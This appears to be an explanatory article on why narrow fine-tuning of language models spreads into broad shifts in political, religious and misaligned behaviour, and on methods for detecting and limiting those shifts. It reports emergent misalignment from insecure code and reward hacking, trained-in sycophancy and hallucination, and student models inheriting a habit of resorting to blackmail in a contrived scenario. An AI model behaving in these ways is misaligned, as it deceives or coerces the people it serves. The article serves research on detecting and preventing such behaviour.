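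Rewarding a model for bad advice through reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

Weakening the model's original assistant character may matter as much as strengthening a new one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* compares misaligned models with control models and identifies the feature whose activity fell most, which it calls an "assistant persona". Strengthening this feature brought the misalignment score below 1%. A model's answers could therefore change partly because it plays the assistant less, even if it adopts no other character. This would look much like lost restraint, since careful,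 balanced answers are part of the assistant's character.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that models trained on insecure code partly lose the ability to maintain a character. When given no role, these models gave ratings bunched near the top of the scale, while the original models gave more structured ratings even when playing toxic characters. Training on secure code did less damage. However, Wang and colleagues cite research in which 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent. The two results are compatible because a judge can find each answer coherent without checking whether the answers agree with one another.

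### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues studied why it usually doesn't. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the work, the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

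One reason a narrow lesson spreads may be that the training data don't distinguish it from a broader one. If every training question is about medicine, a model that gives bad advice on any subject fits the data as well as one that gives bad advice only about medicine. To learn the narrow behavior, the model must also learn to limit its bad advice to medicine, and doing so doesn't improve its fit to the data. Zhang and colleagues' failure to find a narrow solution by changing the learning-rate schedule is consistent with this explanation.

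The broad change can also be very simple. Domingues and colleagues note that emergent misalignment appears even with rank-1 adapters, the smallest form of LoRA, in which each added matrix can change a layer's output along only one direction.

This reasoning also applies to economics and prisons, because training on data about taxes alone never penalises a change in answers about sentencing. It explains better than the two-persona illustration why neutral examples reduced the political shift, since training on them helps preserve the model's earlier behaviour outside economics. But ease of learning explains only why the model learns a broad change rather than a narrow one, not whether that change is a new persona, a shared direction or a loss of restraint.

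### General political neurons

The closest causal evidence on politics comes from a study of cross-topic stances by Zhang and colleagues (not the team that varied learning schedules). They examined individual neurons, the units of a network, in four Llama and Qwen models. For each of six political topics, they trained one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones, then looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the two.

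About 4.35% of neurons passed the threshold on all six topics and were classed as general political neurons. Another 0.65% were specific to one topic. The researchers copied the activity of each group from a right-leaning model into the original model as it generated answers. Copying the general neurons' activity moved answers to the right across topics, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly affected answers on their own topic.

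The general group is nearly seven times as large, so some of its broader effect may come from its size. A stricter test is to freeze the general neurons during fine-tuning and see whether the spillover stops. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average shift on other topics from 0.63 to 0.42. When random neurons were frozen instead, the shift was 0.69, so it matters which neurons are frozen. Zhang and colleagues report the reduction as about 20%, but that is the absolute drop of 0.21 points, which is a third of the original spillover.

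Two thirds of the spillover remained. The reduction ranged from about half after training on crime to 8% after training on science. General political neurons therefore account for only part of the spillover between topics, and other mechanisms must account for the rest.

The existence of these neurons is consistent with both persona inference and shared directions, since they could represent a conservative speaker, a general contrast between left and right, or features of partisan prose. All six topics were political, so the experiment can't show whether the same neurons also affect answers about religion or food. The prompts also told the models to reflect a political leaning, and the judge had no neutral label, so the experiment mostly didn't test the models' willingness to take a side.

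### Belief in God, economics and sports teams

Persona inference best explains the economics result. Training GPT-4.1 on left- and right-leaning economic answers moved its views on other subjects in opposite directions, as expected if the model became more like the people who give such answers. Persona inference fails to predict the sports result, because the models trained on Southern and coastal teams ended up resembling each other. They may not have moved apart because a favourite team is very weak evidence about a speaker. If each of 99 answers were only 1.01 times as likely from a conservative as from anyone else, the probability of a conservative persona would rise from 5% to just 12%. But weak evidence wouldn't explain why the models' ratings became so scattered.

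Persona inference correctly predicts the direction of the shift in belief in God if a speaker who denies being conscious is a materialist. But then claims of consciousness and belief in God should rise together, and they didn't consistently do so after safety ablation.

Shared directions could plausibly explain changes in belief in God. Assistant training in Llama made the directions for attributing minds more opposed to the refusal direction, so a push towards refusal became a stronger push against attributing minds. The evidence is incomplete, because Kim and colleagues didn't measure a direction for belief in God. They also mention that suppressing claims of consciousness impaired theory of mind in the first models they tried, but not in newer releases. If so, such links depend on how developers train a model.

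Shared directions, unlike personas, can explain why the right-leaning economics model prefers "starboard". But a simple left–right direction doesn't predict that the same model would also give more extreme answers to hard-left prompts. It doesn't explain the sports results either. Training on opposite sets of teams should have pushed the two sports models apart if the teams shared any political direction with the test questions, but the models didn't move apart.

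Lost restraint explains those extreme answers on both sides and the sports models' departure from neutral ratings. It can't explain why left- and right-leaning economics shifted political views in opposite directions, because a model that only stops hedging should reveal the same opinions in both cases. It also doesn't easily explain the answers about life after death. The unaltered models already leaned heavily towards "no" when they had to choose, so losing restraint should have left them there or made them firmer. Removing the refusal direction instead brought them close to even between "yes" and "no". Lost restraint can explain this only if "no" was itself a learned way of avoiding the question.

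Loss of coherence fits the sports models best, since they contradicted their own ratings when asked for reasons. It does not explain the economics results, because a model with disrupted opinions should choose left- and right-coded answers about equally often, but the right- and left-leaning economics models mostly chose opposite ones. It also poorly explains the rise in belief in God after safety ablation, which barely changed the models' scores on reasoning tests. It is more plausible for the stronger consciousness steering, under which the models' ratings of very different things moved closer together.

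So far, the causal tests of why a lesson spreads during training concern misalignment and politics. Kim and colleagues changed religious answers by altering models that had already been trained, which doesn't show how training produced those answers. Nadaf's method could be adapted to test this. Researchers could give a model the same text, attributed once to a believer and once to an atheist, and find the subspace that separates the two cases. They could then train three copies of the model to deny being conscious: one with that subspace removed, one with a random subspace removed, and one with no intervention. If all three learned the denial, but belief in God fell only in the two that kept the believer–atheist subspace, this would be the first causal evidence that persona inference explains shifts in religious views.

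## How developers can detect and limit the shifts

A developer can find out whether fine-tuning has changed a model's views without knowing why it happened. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a chatbot on 500 answers about mortgages. To check whether the chatbot now talks differently about God, free will, abortion or taxes, the bank can ask it the same questions before and after training, so it needs to choose the questions and record the first answers before training starts.

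### Preparing the test

The bank should choose its questions before it reads the new chatbot's answers. Otherwise, it would tend to pick the topics on which the answers happened to change. A reasonable set might cover 40 topics in religion, philosophy, morals and politics, with questions worded so that "yes" isn't always the religious or conservative answer. It should also include questions whose answers ought to stay the same, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. The bank would have to write most of the philosophical questions itself, because the existing questionnaires leave out common positions.

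Because a fixed list catches only the shifts that somebody thought to look for, Graham and colleagues suggest automating the search for others. In a rough version, the bank could give the old and new chatbots a few thousand ordinary requests and have a judge model describe any differences in their answers, without specifying what to look for. The bank could then write new questions to test those differences.

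Few-shot prompting can preview the shifts before fine-tuning, although it predicted their direction more reliably for left-leaning economics answers than for right-leaning ones. The preview should use real training examples rather than a description of the persona they suggest. In the test with an AI that claims to be conscious, examples in the prompt came close to matching fine-tuning on average, but a description of the persona led the model to express the related views 82.3% of the time, more than twice as often as fine-tuning did. Even if the preview shows no shift, the bank still has to run the full test, because fine-tuning can change views on topics where prompting doesn't.

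The bank then trains two copies of its chatbot, one on the mortgage answers and one on neutral answers of the same length and format. The same staff might write the neutral answers about opening hours or lost cards so that the writing style matches too.

### How many answers to collect

Small changes take many answers to detect. To compare two models that agree with a statement in shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of their answers, the number of answers needed from each is roughly

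$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, where one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, known as 80% power. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in agreement that there is life after death, a developer needs about 680 answers per model by this formula, or nearly 690 by a slightly more exact version.

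| Rise in agreement | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | about 60 |
| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 10% to 15% | about 690 |
| 10% to 12% | about 3,840 |

These figures assume independent answers, but repeated answers to one question aren't independent evidence about a whole topic. Suppose a developer collects 20 answers to each of 35 questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The 700 answers then provide as much information as 700 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 104, independent ones. Giving both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision, but writing more questions is usually better than repeating a few.

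Testing many topics also raises the risk of false alarms. Testing 40 topics at the 5% level produces two false alarms on average, even if training changed nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 40 brings that chance below 5%, but detecting a rise from 10% to 15% then requires about 1,450 answers per model on each topic.

A second round of testing is often cheaper. The bank could test all 40 topics at the 5% level, then retest only those where the model's views appear to have shifted. If the first round produced two false alarms, an average of 0.1 would remain after the second. The second round should use a new copy trained with a different random seed, because fresh answers from the first copy could repeat a quirk of that training run.

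### Comparing the answers

Suppose the original chatbot affirms life after death in 10% of its answers, the neutral copy in 14% and the mortgage copy in 15%. Then only one of the five extra percentage points can come from the mortgage answers themselves. Customers still hear the claim 50% more often than before, so the bank may want to address the whole increase, but rewriting the mortgage answers would do little to reverse it.

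Developers should ask each question in the bank in both forced-choice and free form, and record support, neutral answers and opposition separately, so that they can tell whether the model has changed its position or become more willing to take sides. They should also ask each question about religion as a believer, as a doubter, and with no hint of the asker's beliefs.

### Persona vectors

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can also look for changes there. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in that activity that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, took the difference in its internal activity, and showed that the resulting vectors can be used to predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow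 fine-tuning.

To monitor a trait, the developer measures how far the model's average activity moves along the vector during fine-tuning. The vector can also flag training data in advance. For each prompt $x_i$, the developer compares the training answer $y_i$ with the answer $y_i^0$ that the model would have given anyway:

$$\Delta P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i^0)\right]\cdot\hat v$$

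Here $h$ is the model's average activity while it processes an answer, $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and $N$ is the number of examples. If the training answers average 2.6 along the vector and the model's own answers average 1.1, the difference of 1.5 means training will probably strengthen the trait. The developer compares against the model's own answers because some prompts bring out a trait no matter who answers them. The developer can also rank individual examples by this difference and read those with the largest differences before training.

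The bank would need to build its own vector for belief in God, for instance by having the chatbot answer the same questions as a believer and as an atheist. It should check that the vector tracks belief rather than style, since Tam found a partisan direction that responded to numbered lists. A vector made before fine-tuning will probably still work afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken early in a base model's training could still steer the finished assistant, even though the model had changed far more by then than a chatbot would from fine-tuning on 500 mortgage answers.

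### Traces of the training data

Persona vectors require the developer to name a trait first. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a method that doesn't. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and subtract one model's activity from the other's at each of the first five tokens:

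$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a piece of text, $N$ is the number of texts, and $h_j$ is the activity at token $j$ in the middle layer. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning topic, so the average difference shows what fine-tuning added to the model's activity whatever the topic. The researchers translate this difference into the words it most resembles. They also add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activity to see what the model writes. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice this way and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling one's return.

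Minder and colleagues gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent without the internal results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent identified precise details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

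Developers usually know the topic of their own data, so the method is most useful for finding traits that the data carry unnoticed. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the agent identified this from the internal results alone. The method could also help a company that downloads a fine-tuned model without its training data. But it mostly reveals the subject of the training rather than spillover into unrelated views. If it found traces of mortgages, the bank still wouldn't know whether its chatbot's views on abortion had shifted.

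A missing trace doesn't rule out spillover either. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, because every training example shares one subject and the model can lower its penalty by always representing that subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But when Graham and colleagues used the same proportion, the left-leaning economics model kept about half of its political shift. The two studies used different models and data, but together they suggest that spillover can remain after the traces fade. Minder and colleagues also found that training in the style of a general chat assistant left few traces or none.

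### Testing after release

A chatbot's views can change after release, when its operator edits the system prompt or its supplier updates the underlying model. Outsiders without access to the model's weights may also want to check for such changes. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test for this purpose. An auditor asks a model a few open questions about a subject such as religion, collects several answers to each, and later asks the same questions again. A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then averages the lists from each round and measures how similar the two averages are.

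To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the auditor pools the earlier and later answers to each question, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce averages as dissimilar as the real ones, the p-value is 0.003, and the auditor concludes that something has changed.

Kröger and Barkett tested the method on models given a biased system prompt, such as one describing the model as a Christian who believes the Bible. The method detected 73 of 77 religious changes in GPT-4o and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4. In the political tests, they told the models to let belief in a conspiracy theory guide their answers without mentioning it, and asked only general political questions. The method still detected 185 of 186 changes across three models. When the prompt stayed the same, it raised 3 false alarms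 in 69 religious comparisons, about what one would expect at the 5% level.

None of these changes involved fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually alters a model's style, and the test responds to any change in the answers, so an alarm after new fine-tuning would mean little until somebody had scored the stances in those answers. This problem mostly doesn't arise with system prompts, though Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger the test. The test also doesn't show the direction of a shift.

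The test can also miss real changes. The questions may not cover the topic that shifted, or opposite shifts may cancel out in the average. Because the test compares new answers with answers collected before the change, it can't detect a bias the model already had. If an auditor compares each week only with the week before, a slow drift may never trigger an alarm, so it is safer to keep comparing with the first week. Weekly testing at the 5% level also produces 2 or 3 false alarms a year per subject, and Kröger and Barkett warn that regular monitoring needs a correction for this.

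### Inoculation prompting

If testing reveals a shift, the bank can retrain the chatbot on mortgages using a method that has less effect on everything else. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted trait, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

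Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the training answers are. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes a Spanish answer likely, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The two-persona illustration gives the same result, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the security-course version of the insecure-code experiment also worked as an inoculation.

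Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from reward hacking, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. It also reduced misalignment from training on statements of unpopular tastes, which contain nothing evil. The effect depends on the instruction's meaning, since a prompt that described the hidden coding errors worked, but a similar one that only mentioned writing code did not.

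To use the method against political or religious spillover, a developer must first measure the shift to know which trait to name. The trait can also come back. Insecure-code models trained with the instruction sometimes gave broadly misaligned answers when a later prompt told them "You write insecure code", a sentence they had never seen in training. Tan and colleagues can't fully explain this, and they didn't test political stances. A simple next experiment would be to fine-tune a model on right-leaning economics answers with an added instruction such as "You are a free-market economist", then ask it about prisons.

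### Steering during training

Developers can also account for an unwanted trait in advance with preventative steering, which adds the trait's persona vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. This may also explain why steering a model away from a misalignment direction during training increased misalignment in one run by Drake and Eberstadt, since the weights would have had to compensate for the steering.

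*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three small models. Fine-tuning on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination (making things up) raised the models' scores for those traits to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the scores that remained with the strongest steering, and how that steering affected responses to harmful requests in the hallucination runs.

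| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering only partly prevented the traits. It affected refusals more than hallucination, although it wasn't meant to change refusals. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have counteracted this. That side effect was welcome, but steering against sycophancy raised the success rate of harmful requests in Llama from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark while lowering it on another. General knowledge scores hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

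A vector for religious belief could have similar side effects. Kim and colleagues found that, in Llama, the direction for attributing minds to non-human things partly opposes the direction for refusing requests. A developer who steers a model along either direction should also test for changes in the behavior tied to the other.

### Staying close to the starting model

In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, limiting how far the weights could move reduced spillover mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour it was being trained on. The slope of their fitted line shows how quickly an unwanted behaviour rises in a new field as it rises in the training field. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, varying weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, or the size of the matrices in LoRA changed the slope for unsafe advice by no more than 0.13. Lower learning rates and shorter training also left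 models on roughly the same line.

Training only the last three layers worked better. In the same Qwen model, it lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training every layer. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. So once a model had learned the bad medical advice well, training the later layers led to less unsafe advice on other topics for the same amount of learning. Which layers were trained didn't affect how far sycophancy spread. This method therefore probably wouldn't stop a chatbot from becoming more willing to agree with believers about heaven, and its effect on political stances is unknown.

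The KL penalty in preference optimisation limits drift more directly, but it normally covers only the training prompts. A developer could also apply it to prompts about religion and politics, excluding the test questions, to penalise drift on those subjects. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data also helps preserve earlier behaviour, though Graham and colleagues found uneven results.

### Filtering data and replacing answers

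Developers can also remove training examples that show an unwanted trait, but Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that filtering supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. Filtering might be expected to work better because Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning combined, not from later reinforcement learning.

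The report concerns hereditary traits, which a student model picks up by training on a teacher model's answers. One such trait was Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. To find its source, the researchers mixed answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro with answers from other models. They treated separately the 734 of the 10,000 prompts where an answer mentioned a date.

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Doubts about the date |
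|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | From the other models | Present |
| From the other models | From Gemini | Largely absent |
| Removed | From Gemini | Present |

Replacing the teacher's answers to these prompts worked, but removing the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of a habit of resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, where the important prompts were 540 role-play prompts.

Google DeepMind's researchers think that when the date prompts are removed, the student learns to doubt the date from related behaviour in the remaining answers. It then has no examples of how to treat a date, but it still has thousands of answers in Gemini's manner, and doubting the date is consistent with them. When another model answers the date prompts instead, the student has hundreds of examples of accepting the date. The researchers can't yet say whether the student infers a whole character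 from the remaining answers or generalises from milder cases that the filter missed. They consider subliminal learning unlikely, because the teacher and student started from different weights.

Students don't copy their teachers exactly, either. They doubted the date less often than their teachers did but resorted to blackmail more often. A developer who has a larger model write training answers should therefore ask the teacher the test questions before training and the student afterwards. If the student has picked up a political or religious lean, it may be better to have a different model rewrite the answers on related subjects. Doubting the date is a factual error, though, and Google DeepMind didn't test whether opinions respond in the same way.

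### What developers publish

Two large developers have described how they test for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses paired requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic healthcare policy and another to argue for a Republican one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with questions on each topic worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative.

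| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| What graders look for | Equal help for both sides, mention of opposing views, refusals | Personal opinions, one-sided coverage, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, refusals |
| Models compared | Six, from five companies | Four, all from OpenAI |
| Results on religion or metaphysics | None | None |

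On Anthropic's measure of equal help, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The 0.01% figure is hard to interpret because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

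Both companies use language models as graders. Anthropic's grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed with one another on 85%. Agreement between models doesn't prove that their grades are right, since they may share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one systematic disagreement, in which GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This affected Llama 4 most, so its score depends on what a grader counts as help.

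These tests compare finished models, which differ in far more than one stage of training, and neither publication gives results from before and after any single stage. Anthropic could easily supply them for Claude's character training, which rewards a list of traits, several of them about political balance. One trait is respect for traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints, and training for it might also change how Claude talks about religion. Anthropic could find out by asking the same questions about God to copies of Claude saved before and after the character training.
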